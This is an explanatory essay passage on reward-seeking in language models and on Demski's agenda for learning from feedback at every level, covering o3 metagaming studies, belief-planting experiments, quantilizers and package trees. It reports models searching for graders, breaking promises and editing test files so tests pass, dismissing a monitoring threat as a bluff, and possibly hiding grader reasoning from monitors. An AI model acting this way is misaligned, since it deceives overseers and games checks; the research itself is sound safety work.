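Recent models often write out their reasoning, so researchers can search it for signs of interest in the grader. In March 2026 OpenAI described a study, conducted with Apollo Research, of such reasoning in its reasoning model o3. The study covered a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. It tracked metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the story of the task. For example, a model playing a clerk who has to file a report is metagaming if it starts reasoning about how software will score the report.

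Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In some environments it increased even though the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader in its working environment. It used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these uses only after a lot of manual reading.

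Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training, so being rewarded for cheating doesn't seem to be what made the model focus on reward. The model also didn't adopt the openly malicious character that researchers have seen in some other models after harmful training. OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about how a task will be scored helps with almost any task, so training on many tasks may select for it.

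*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests more directly whether a model obeys a grader rather than just thinking about it, by giving the model an instruction that conflicts with a hint about the scoring. For example, the instruction asks for an even number while the hint indicates that odd numbers are rewarded. A late copy of o3 from the same phase of training followed the hint more often than an early copy did, and more often than the o3 that OpenAI released. This held across different names for the reward and different wordings of the instruction. The late copy even worked out a hint written in a deliberately unreadable programming language.

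The late copy still sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, and even when told that people would read its reasoning whenever it did. Sometimes it concluded that the threat to read its reasoning was a bluff. But because the hint was part of the prompt, a model might take it for the real instruction, or suspect a test and try to guess what the tester hoped to see. The researchers warn that the results are hard to interpret because the model considers nearly every possible reading of the prompt at length.

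### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of the experiments described so far cleanly separates a habit of exploiting scores from the pursuit of reward. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes dirt under the rug because this has always earned good ratings. We could tell the two apart by convincing it that the supervisor has started to look there. The robot will stop if it wants good ratings, but carry on if it only has a habit.

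A robot that wants to please the supervisor might stop too, since it could infer from her inspection that she cares about the rug. The test therefore needs a case where the robot believes that the rating and the supervisor's wishes conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes such a test for language models. Most of it uses choices of programming style that have no right answer. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The researchers make two copies of a model and give them opposite beliefs about who prefers which style.

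| What drives the model's choice | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Its usual style | Its usual style |
| What users want | Loops | Comprehensions |
| What the grader rewards | Comprehensions | Loops |

The researchers train each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and interviews that treat these claims as fact. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer, but never how an AI model behaves, so that the model can't simply imitate an example. The researchers don't put the claims in the prompt because capable models may recognise a test. In one trial, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

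If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

where R₁ is the share for the first copy and R₂ the share for the second. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users. A model with a fixed habit scores zero. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a model already picks one style nearly all the time.

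Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three versions. On the three other sets of tasks, it identified the right target for two versions, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the method, because the original model already leaned the same way.

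They then tested four copies of o3 from successive points in the training phase that OpenAI had studied, again before safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed, whether the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to anything it had read about authorities. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some of the others.

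A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader wanted the job finished and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the job finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference in log-odds |
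|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the first set, so that set didn't create its dishonesty. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. The early copy became more honest with both sets, presumably because all the documents discussed promises and made them more salient, so comparing the two sets is more informative than looking at either figure alone. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

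### Cheats that become reward-seekers

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests may be a reward hacker without being a reward-seeker. To see whether the two occur together in practice, they examined two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

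When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward and learned to cheat faster.

These documents never mentioned test files, so learning a trick wouldn't obviously explain why the cheating model changed how it built lists. The change suggests that it had learned something broader. Exploiting one flawed score can thus lead to a more general tendency to pursue what earns reward, at least in models of this kind. This doesn't always happen, since Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat but changed much less.

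Another test is to examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, which found that this activity reflected unspoken reasoning about graders. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation influenced its decisions.

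### Knowing what people want and doing something else

The late copy of o3 hadn't simply misunderstood its developers. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, it recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grader would run tests on the code, and broke its promise so that the tests would pass. Similarly, the cleaning robot could know that the floor should be clean and that the rater misses hidden dirt, and still hide the dirt because that gets good ratings.

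This weakens the hope that a model will behave well once it has correctly inferred what people mean. If the late copy is typical, a model can learn both what people want and what gets rewarded, and reinforcement learning can teach it to act on the second. The result is also some evidence against Turner's suggestion that reward mostly strengthens motives that aren't about reward, although he recommends establishing good values early, and o3's training wasn't designed to do that.

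The evidence is limited to one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra documents might change a model in unintended ways, and a more capable model might detect that its beliefs were planted. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so a result near zero on a new model might only mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. Some of these problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between early and late copies, which all received the same documents. The researchers also considered other explanations for the increase, including longer reasoning and a greater ability to absorb the documents, but found none adequate.

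Even a perfect version of Højmark and colleagues' test would not show why a model pursues reward. The model might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might have some other aim and try to score well so that developers don't retrain it. Either kind of model would follow the grader in the test, but the second would be much more worrying once it had a chance to act unobserved.

People disagree about which of the two interpretations fits o3 better. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't cheat so openly, because developers can easily train that behaviour away. One of the researchers replied that the model had little to lose, since nobody had yet trained it to seem well behaved and openly pursuing reward had served it well. The researcher doubted that this model could coherently pursue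 a secret long-term goal, but thought that its motives were still impossible to identify. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it reasons at length about what the question is meant to test.

### After safety training

These copies of o3 hadn't received the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release. OpenAI compared the late copy with the released model on several of the same tests. On a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On a test that gives a model a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

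The first of these results could mean that the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it still reasons about the grader but no longer writes this down. OpenAI hasn't yet been able to distinguish the two. A model that already tries to work out what its grader rewards can pass safety training by working out what the new grader rewards. Training that catches a misaligned action may then correct the model's guess about the grader without changing its tendency to make such guesses.

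Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The figures include only metagaming that the models put into words, and the two rates can't be compared because they come from different models.

Giving a released model opposite beliefs about its grader would be a more direct check, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 only before its safety training, but their results for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 provide some evidence about finished models. The 33-point shift in gpt-oss-120b suggests that a released model can lean markedly towards the grader. The 2-point shift in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, because the documents described OpenAI's graders, which may not be particularly relevant to another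 company's model.

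## What would it take to learn how to interpret feedback?

If a supervisor finds dirt under the rug and gives the cleaning robot a low mark, the robot may learn to sweep properly or to hide the dirt better, since the mark is consistent with both lessons. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski argues that people should be able to correct what a system learns from their feedback. This requires the system to learn what the feedback means and to accept feedback on its reasoning as well as its results.

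He offers a research agenda, not a finished design. It consists of requirements, some of which concern the loss function, the measure of a system's error that training tries to minimise.

| Requirement | Reason | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Any single rating, rule or example may be wrong | One good mark for a dirty floor doesn't settle that dirt is acceptable |
| Uncertain feedback | People are often unsure, and should be able to say so | The supervisor marks a floor "probably clean" because the light was poor |
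| Reinterpretable feedback | People make systematic mistakes and use words loosely | The robot works out that marks given just before lunch are careless |
| No perfect loss function | Any formula for good behaviour will be wrong somewhere | Neither "no visible dirt" nor "the supervisor approves" is safe to maximise |
| Learning at all levels, with sharing between them | The rule for learning from feedback may be wrong too, and people can comment on only a few levels | She can correct how the robot learns from her marks, and the correction carries over to how it learns from other people |
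| Process-level feedback | Some faults lie in how a system reached an answer | She objects to a plan because the robot began by asking what she would overlook |
| Whole-process feedback | A part that nobody can criticise may have the same faults | She can also object to the component that checks the plans |
| Learned generalisation | People can't inspect every line of reasoning | After a few objections, the robot avoids similar reasoning that she has never seen |

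Demski later felt that he hadn't explained why these belong together, and *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) gives four separate reasons. The first is that people can't write a trustworthy loss function at any level, so a system should stay uncertain at every level and keep learning. The second is that people will make mistakes in their ratings, their formulas and the system's architecture, and they should be able to recover from all of them. The third is that engineers can penalise a neural network for various things, but nobody has a theory of feedback on reasoning as rigorous as the existing theory of learning from data. The last is mathematical curiosity about how far learning theory can go.

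### Feedback with an uncertain meaning

Statisticians already have ways to handle evidence that may be wrong. Suppose the supervisor glances at a floor in poor light and is 90 per cent sure that it is clean, while the robot's own sensors put the chance at 10 per cent. In a Jeffrey update, the robot adopts her figure of 90 per cent. With virtual evidence, she states only how strongly her glance supports "clean", say by 9 to 1, and the robot multiplies its odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio to get even odds.

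Demski prefers virtual evidence because the person giving feedback doesn't have to know the right final probability, which would depend on everything the robot has seen. With either method, the robot can later decide that the person was wrong if it sees enough contrary evidence, but it can't decide that it misunderstood what kind of evidence the person was giving.

Suppose a robot's user approves of bleach on the wooden floor twice, both times just before lunch. If each approval favours bleach by 9 to 1, even odds become 81 to 1. The robot then notices that she approves of everything before lunch. Those two approvals are no longer evidence either way, so the odds should return to even. The robot can't make this correction if it kept only the figure of 81 to 1. It needs a record of each approval and when she gave it, along with some hypotheses about what her approval means at different times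 of day.

Words shift in meaning too. People who call something weird may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and people who claim not to understand a proposal often mean that they don't endorse it. A learner's own categories can also change. In Demski's example, a system that decides the distinction between fruit and vegetables isn't useful should still keep what it learned from labels that used the distinction. Likewise, if the supervisor has marked a patch of floor "dirty" and the robot discovers that the patch is worn varnish, it should stop scrubbing but remember that she dislikes how the patch looks.

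One reader of *Learning Normativity*, who had worked on the same problem, proposed starting from a model of communication in which the learner assumes that the speaker chose each message to be understood. In the word game Codenames, the clue "blue" could refer to sky and sapphire or to sky and water. A partner who meant sky and water would probably have said "weather", so sky and sapphire is the better guess. Similarly, if the supervisor says that the kitchen floor is fine, the robot can infer that the hall floor probably isn't.

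Demski agreed that his own model lacked any such idea. He objected that designers would have to build in one particular model of communication, which the system could never get beyond. The reader had suggested that the system might treat its own source code as another message from people, possibly with errors. Demski thought this would be very difficult, and the reader conceded that there was essentially no theory of how a system would get beyond its first model.

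### The regress

The same difficulty appears at whatever level designers specify by hand. They could write down what a clean floor is, but they would get it wrong. They could have the robot learn it from the supervisor's marks, but then they need a rule for learning from marks, and a bad rule leads to wireheading, manipulation or the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Armstrong would resolve that ambiguity by giving the learner the right assumptions about people. If designers can't write those down either, they could have the robot learn them, but then they need a rule for learning assumptions about people. In Demski's view, each step gains something but leaves a new rule to specify.

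He wants a single learner to handle all the levels together. *Normativity* (2020) describes an updating process that "can change its mind about any particular thing". A separate learner for each level wouldn't work, because there would be infinitely many to train and people can comment on only a few levels. So most of what the learner knows about the higher levels has to come from the lower ones. For example, a preference for simple hypotheses is a reasonable starting point at nearly every level, though it isn't enough by itself.

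Sharing matters because doubt at a higher level can make learning at a lower one impossible. Suppose the supervisor has a green button and her presses are right 90 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that green means "clean", one press favours "clean" by 9 to 1. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that green means "needs cleaning". Then it expects a green press with probability

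0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

on a clean floor and 0.26 on a dirty one, and the press favours "clean" by less than 3 to 1. If both meanings are equally likely, the press carries no information about the floor. Pressing the button a hundred times wouldn't help. The robot needs something from outside the ratings, such as an explanation or what it has learned about buttons elsewhere.

### Judging the reasoning

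Demski claims that judging answers can't eliminate wireheading or manipulation, but that people could point out examples of right and wrong reasoning. Judging answers isn't enough because ratings can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same ratings. To see how judging reasoning could help, imagine two robots that sweep equally well. One decides to sweep the corner because there is dirt there, and the other because the supervisor will look there. They leave identical floors and get identical marks. If the supervisor can see their reasoning, she can object to the second robot's before it leads the robot to sweep dirt under the rug.

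Her objections are also feedback, so the robot could misread them too. It could come to treat "good reasoning" as whatever reasoning she will approve, and her objections would fit that misreading. But the new misreading is itself part of the robot's reasoning, so she can object to it if she finds it. If she can only give marks, she can't object to it even when she knows exactly where it is. The claim seems right if it is about which parts of the robot's reasoning people can give feedback on. It doesn't follow that they will give feedback on the right parts.

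Demski himself names three obstacles:

- People would need powerful tools to see what a system is computing. They could label only simple examples, and the system would have to generalise correctly to reasoning that nobody can follow.
- The system has to start out in a good state, because a system that already misreads people can misread their comments on its reasoning.
- A learner has to run its hypotheses in order to evaluate them. A harmful hypothesis with a tiny probability could still do damage while it runs, if it finds a flaw in the software around it.

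The first obstacle seems the most serious, since everything else depends on people being able to see the reasoning that they judge.

Alignment researchers usually distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue it. Process-level feedback blurs the distinction because people also judge the system's internal workings. In principle, a system that accepted the right feedback on all its workings would have no separate inner alignment problem.

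"Process" has a weaker meaning in much of the later literature. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the developers of the research assistant Elicit, contrasts its approach with training every component on one overall feedback signal. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes the main ingredients of one such proposal as isolating the AI while it thinks and training it with MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues tested. Under MONA, the supervisor will approve of moving the sofa if it looks sensible, regardless of how the AI arrived at the suggestion. Demski wants her to be able to approve the move while still objecting to the AI's reason for suggesting it.

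### Striking out a bad hypothesis

The obvious way to give a Bayesian learner process-level feedback is to delete one of its hypotheses. Suppose a robot has four hypotheses about what it should do with dirt. The supervisor inspects the one about the rug and deletes it. The robot then sets that hypothesis's probability to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 100 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
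|---|---|---|
| Remove the dirt | 40% | 50% |
| Hide it under the rug | 20% | 0% |
| Hide it under the sofa | 20% | 25% |
| Hide it behind the cupboard | 20% | 25% |

The overall probability of hiding dirt has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent. But the sofa and the cupboard have each become more likely as hiding places, and hiding dirt under the sofa is still half as likely as removing it. The robot has learned nothing about hiding places in general. She would have to find and delete every one of them, and a real learner may have millions.

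Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are computer programs and shorter programs start with higher probabilities. Programs that begin with the same code form a branch. Deleting a harmful program makes the other programs in its branch more probable, though ideally it would make them less so.

To generalise, the robot needs beliefs about what makes a hypothesis bad. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that hiding dirt is a fault, one shared by the rug, sofa and cupboard hypotheses. If it is, the supervisor is certain to delete the rug hypothesis when she inspects it. If it isn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that she deletes it for some other reason. Her deletion then raises the probability of a shared fault from 50 to 91 per cent. If the robot multiplies the probabilities of the sofa and cupboard hypotheses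 by the remaining 9 per cent, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100 per cent, those two fall to about 4 per cent each and the hypothesis of removing the dirt rises to 92 per cent.

The robot can now extend a single deletion to other hypotheses, using a rule for recognising which ones share a fault. But the supervisor has only given feedback on the hypotheses, not on the rule. If the rule has been trained to detect the word "hide", it will pass a plan to "store" the dirt under the sofa. Demski calls this the next most naive model after plain deletion. It has a lower level of hypotheses about the world and an upper level of hypotheses about which of the lower ones are bad. People can't give process-level feedback on the upper level, and there is no reason to expect fewer bad hypotheses there. A third level to judge the second would have the same problem.

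One reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* thought that a couple of people working part-time might overcome this obstacle within a few years. The reader suggested that the system could log its thoughts, and a component could read the log, judge it and modify the system, occasionally including itself. Demski didn't claim it would take longer. He had mainly wanted to keep readers from thinking that adding a level would solve the problem.

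Demski explained why a system that judges itself is awkward for Bayesian theory. Suppose hypothesis A implies that B is well reasoned and C is not, and then the state of the floor counts against A. Presumably B should lose some support and C should gain some, although the floor had no bearing on either. If C implies something about A, the robot's trust in A then changes again, so how much it trusts a hypothesis can depend on how much it trusts that same hypothesis. Bayes' rule moves probability according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened, and it doesn't account for these secondary effects. Demski thinks each of his requirements might have an easy answer alone, but the easy answers may not combine.

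For many learners, learning theorists can prove that the predictions won't be much worse in the long run than those of the best available hypothesis. Demski points out that, in Bayesian setups such as Solomonoff induction, these guarantees cover predictions about what the learner will observe, but not updates in response to comments on its hypotheses. There is therefore no guarantee that enough comments will teach the learner to tell good reasoning from bad.

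### Listening and reinterpreting

If a robot can reinterpret its supervisor's feedback, it can also dismiss feedback it should follow. Suppose it has concluded that she objects to things before lunch only because she is hungry. If she objects to that conclusion before lunch, the robot will dismiss that objection for the same reason. But a robot that takes all feedback literally also fails. If she says "stop moving the sofa", it will refuse to move the sofa next week when she asks it to clean underneath.

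In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski splits reinterpretable feedback into two demands that are in tension. "Robust listening" means that a system should never reach a state in which people can't correct it. "Arbitrary reinterpretation" means that the system should be able to completely revise its interpretation of their feedback.

He proposes using the same feedback repeatedly. The system first takes all of it literally and learns from it an initial way to interpret feedback. It then uses that method to reinterpret all the feedback, which gives it a better method, and repeats this until another round changes nothing. If the supervisor objects to the hunger theory, the literal first round counts against any interpretation of her feedback that includes the theory. In later rounds, the system can then work out that "stop moving the sofa" applied to one afternoon. Its final interpretation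 can be as subtle as the evidence supports, though literal feedback always shapes the starting point.

This assumes that all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people watch a system and then correct it, and Demski admits that a partly trained system could easily start to ignore feedback on important matters where it is confident that people are wrong. Retraining from scratch whenever new feedback arrives would be the ideal remedy, but it would be far too expensive. He suggests retraining often in the early stages and hopes for an engineering solution later.

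Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, presented the problem to Demski as a dilemma. If the order of the feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows, but if it doesn't, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that restarting avoids both problems, since the system uses all the feedback in every round and still interprets it better in later rounds than in the first. They did not resolve the disagreement, as Shah still thought the first few pieces of feedback might lock something in and Demski thought this was plainly wrong for a system that restarts.

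Demski seems to be right about the order of feedback. Suppose the supervisor praises floors with hidden dirt all Monday, then explains on Tuesday that she never looks under the rug. A robot that has already learned from Monday's praise might take the explanation as a tip on where to hide dirt. A robot that restarts considers the praise and the explanation together. But restarting doesn't protect against feedback that is bad as a whole. If she praises hidden dirt for a year and never explains, a first round that takes her ratings literally will favour hiding dirt, whatever order the ratings come in.

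### Do people have to judge every level?

Shah had broader doubts about the agenda. He wasn't sure that people can give good feedback at high levels, because people thinking in the abstract often miss considerations that would be obvious to them in a concrete case. The supervisor can tell whether a floor is clean, and she may have a view on whether the robot should discount the marks she gives before lunch. She would find it much harder to say how the robot should judge rules for discounting marks, and a confident answer might well be bad.

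Demski replied that a system should be able to handle feedback at any level, but that people don't have to supply it at every level. One comment can teach the system about several levels at once. If the supervisor corrects the way the robot discounts her marks, her correction is also an example of how to judge such rules. The same network produces the answers at every level, so a change that fixes one answer will probably affect others. Some lessons, such as not accepting a conclusion just because it is convenient, apply directly at any level.

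Shah asked whether a system limited to five levels would be enough if people turned out to be unable to comment on the sixth. Demski said it would depend on the reason. If people can't keep that many levels in mind, he would want the system to reason as though it had received the comments they would make with better memories. He noted that the most natural way to extend a pattern of human judgements is to copy the way they deteriorate, so people would have to teach the system to extend what they would endorse rather than what they would do. Throughout, he relied on the hope that trained systems would generalise lessons correctly between levels, but he had no experiments to support this.

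Shah also questioned whether all the levels are necessary. A training method can use a crude model of people, such as Boltzmann rationality, and still produce a system that interprets people more carefully. For example, developers could fine-tune GPT-3 to follow the intended meaning of instructions and not just their literal wording. Shah would settle for a more modest property that persists as the system improves. The system might act freely only in situations on an approved list, which developers could lengthen over time, and otherwise fall back on safe behaviour. In his view, no method has to work at every level of capability, as long as people can notice when one stops working and fix it.

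Demski accepted that the crude model works fairly well for current systems. But the model treats the most probable choice as the best one, and he expected a much more capable system to draw dramatically wrong conclusions from it, especially where people usually make mistakes. He also doubted that developers would notice in time. GPT-3 can imitate many different people, so its imitation of any one of them must show only part of what it has learned. Demski's main crux was that developers who think their methods are good enough for a certain level of capability also need to know that their system hasn't passed that level.

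Later experiments support parts of both positions. Shah expected that crude feedback could produce a good understanding of people, and the late copy of o3 did know what OpenAI's leadership wanted when it broke its promise. Shah had also said that the remaining problems with such training would mostly be about whether the network had really learned the intended concept. Even that seems too optimistic for o3, which had learned the concept, but something else determined its action. Richer hypotheses about what feedback means wouldn't obviously have helped, but feedback on how the model chose its action might have. This suggests that process-level feedback is the more urgent of Demski's requirements.

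People can fix a method after it fails only if someone notices the failure, and the people who judged Wen and colleagues' models often didn't.

### The peer review

In June 2021, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed *Learning Normativity* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as part of an attempt to bring something like academic peer review to the site. They found its description of the problems valuable but objected to its main example, language use, because there is no single correct way to use a language. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres expect different things. In the reviewers' view, a machine that used language better than people would be doing well at many tasks with separate norms rather than approaching one ideal.

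This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't weaken the requirements much. A robot that cleans a hospital and a nursery has to learn a different standard for each. In both places, some floors are cleaner than others, the people in charge sometimes misjudge how clean they are, and nobody has a complete rule. The robot also has to work out which standard each comment is about, which is another reason to want feedback it can reinterpret.

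The reviewers also complained that Demski never defines "feedback", "process" or "learning", and that much has to be clarified before anyone piles up layers of feedback. They went through his ways of stopping the regress and found none satisfying:

- A system could learn how to get from the feedback people give to what they mean. This restates the problem, because the system would learn it from feedback that it can't fully trust.
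- One learner could cover all the levels. Some principle such as a preference for simplicity might apply throughout, but people would still need a way to correct how the learner applies it. The higher levels would also have to hold only a limited amount of useful information.
- One level could accept feedback about itself. The outcome would then depend heavily on where it starts, and two such systems might examine themselves carefully and reach different conclusions about the same norms.

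They added that a research agenda doesn't need to have solutions. The last point is hard to answer, though, because Demski's own worry about starting in a good state is essentially the same. Learning at every level opens more of the starting assumptions to correction, but two learners with different assumptions may still interpret the same correction differently.

Demski accepted a standard of success that partly meets this. A reader suggested aiming for a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on, instead of for correct norms, and Demski agreed. He hoped to get there by ensuring that people who can say what a better mechanism would do can tell the system, and that the system takes it into account. Two systems that meet this standard might still differ, but only in ways that nobody could explain to either of them as a mistake.

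### Written rules and private reasoning

AI companies now give models a good deal of feedback in words. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI maintains the Model Spec. Both documents describe how models should behave and weigh competing considerations. In Demski's terms, they combine rules that usually apply with some advice on how to think. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes deliberative alignment, a method that lets models reason about the company's written safety policies while they decide how to answer a risky request.

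Written principles have an advantage over ratings because they can cover cases that no rater has seen. The supervisor could write that the floor should be clean even where she never looks, and that the robot should tell her when it has failed. These instructions distinguish a clean floor from a floor she thinks is clean, which a year of marks might not do.

But somebody still has to interpret the sentence. If training rewards behaviour that a grader considers consistent with the document, the grader's reading becomes the standard, and a model may learn the document as a guide to what graders like. The late copy of o3 already reasoned about its grader in that way, though this was before its safety training. Developers can rewrite a document when they see models misapply it. This is a kind of higher-level learning, but the model takes part in it only if its training also teaches it to question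 how it reads the text.

Companies are more cautious about judging a model's reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training in which automated graders mistakenly had access to that reasoning. OpenAI's evidence made it less worried about these particular incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure from such grading would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It kept its policy and began working on better ways to prevent accidents. Redwood Research reviewed the post and mostly agreed with the analysis.

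Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can teach it to write such reasoning, whether or not that reasoning leads to its actions. Demski's process-level feedback is supposed to apply to the computation itself, and the written reasoning is only part of that computation. If the supervisor graded a diary in which the robot explained its plans, she would be rating a second product alongside the floor. OpenAI's policy therefore rules out one way of correcting a model's reasoning so that people can keep using that reasoning to find what needs correcting.

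## Has a system that learns at every level been specified?

Abram Demski has twice proposed a learner that would accept feedback at every level, and he found serious faults in both designs. He based both on quantilizers, the limited optimisers that did well on average in the gridworld with a corrupt tile.

### Picking at random from the best plans

A quantilizer needs three inputs:

- a value function, which ranks the options;
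- a safe distribution, which is a source of options that are seldom catastrophic, such as the plans a careful human cleaner might make;
- a fraction q, which sets how hard it optimises.

It ranks the options in the safe distribution, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. If an option from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability c, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ c / q

Suppose the safe distribution consists of a million equally likely plans, one of which is to drug the supervisor. A badly wrong value function ranks that plan first, so a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with q set to 1 per cent picks at random from the 10,000 top-ranked plans, so it chooses that plan one time in 10,000. The bound holds however bad the value function is, because at worst it puts every catastrophic plan in the top fraction.

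This safety reduces performance. With q at 100 per cent, the robot does what a careful cleaner might do, and with q at one in a million it is a maximiser again. *Learning Normativity* suggests calculating q from an estimate of c and the level of risk people will accept. If they accept a risk of one in 10,000 and c is one in a million, q should be 1 per cent. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of c, and somebody must first find a safe distribution.

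### Packages that choose packages

Quantilizers suit Demski's purpose because they never rely fully on a value function. But designers could get any of a quantilizer's three inputs wrong if they wrote them by hand, so he wanted the system to learn all three. A second quantilizer could choose the value function, for example, but it would need three inputs of its own, which other quantilizers would have to choose, and so on without end.

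Demski's way out is to use one kind of object throughout. He calls it a UTAA, short for "unified type for all arguments", but "package" will do here. Each package is a compact program that can supply four things:

- an answer, such as a plan for cleaning the floor;
- a value function that ranks packages;
- a safe distribution over packages;
- a fraction q.

A quantilizer takes the value function from one package, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from a third, and outputs a new package. Three such outputs can feed another quantilizer, which makes a tree. With three levels, the system draws 27 packages from a starting distribution and combines them in threes to get nine, then three, then one. The user reads the answer in the last package. A tree with ten levels needs 59,049 starting packages.

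Demski wants the tree to be so tall that another level would make no difference. Write Q(x, y, z) for the package that a quantilizer produces from packages x, y and z. A distribution D is stationary if

x, y and z drawn independently from D ⇒ Q(x, y, z) is also distributed as D

He compares this to a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. Statisticians often run such a chain until it reaches a stationary distribution, meaning that further steps don't change the distribution of states. A stationary distribution of packages combines learning, learning how to learn and all the higher levels into one object.

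Many distributions are stationary, and most of them are useless or worse. If every package rated hidden dirt highly and considered only packages like itself, the tree would produce such packages forever. People therefore have to steer the system through its starting distribution. The learner holds beliefs about which starting distribution is right, and runs the tree to work out where each would lead. Every stationary distribution can still be reached this way, because it can serve as its own starting point.

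A tree combines many draws, so the learner can't simplify the problem by looking for the single right starting package. Demski illustrates this with two flips of a coin. The results never differ if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but they differ half the time if the coin is fair. Similarly, a mixture of two harmless kinds of package might produce a harmful one.

When the supervisor rejects a package, the learner lowers the probability of the starting distributions that tend to produce it. Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely, and one leads to hiding dirt under the rug 30 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. If the learner multiplies the probability of each by the share of its output that she hasn't rejected, the first one's probability falls from 50 to 41 per cent. Deleting only the rug hypothesis made the sofa a more likely hiding place, but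 this update can make it less likely, because a starting distribution that often leads to the rug probably contains many value functions that ignore hidden dirt.

People could give feedback on any level by turning it into a verdict on packages. Rejecting an answer would count against every package containing it. People could also compare a package's safe distribution with records of what people actually do. To give feedback on how to judge safe distributions, they could look at how one package's value function scores another package's safe distribution. Value functions could also take other packages' code as input, so people could teach them to give low scores to suspicious reasoning.

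Demski acknowledged that this would take an enormous amount of computation, because without a better algorithm, every update means running a large tree many times. He also judged the model against his own list of requirements and found two important failures.

The more serious limitation is that the model can't reinterpret feedback. Designers set the rule that turns a comment into an update in advance, and nothing the packages learn will change it. The packages might learn that the supervisor's marks are careless before lunch, but the rule would still give those marks full weight.

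The other failure concerns feedback on the whole process. Suppose most of the starting packages are harmful. They could choose successors that look safe but contain a subtle, dangerous bug. By the time the tree settles, the original packages would be gone, so people inspecting the final packages wouldn't find them. People could search the starting distribution and delete the harmful packages there, but no package chose those, so the learner couldn't also apply the feedback to whatever chose them.

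The one remedy Demski saw was to consider only starting distributions that are already stationary. A harmful package at the start would then also appear at the end, along with the packages that select it. But he didn't know how to find these distributions without running the tree, and running the tree means running code that may be harmful.

### Systems that judge one another

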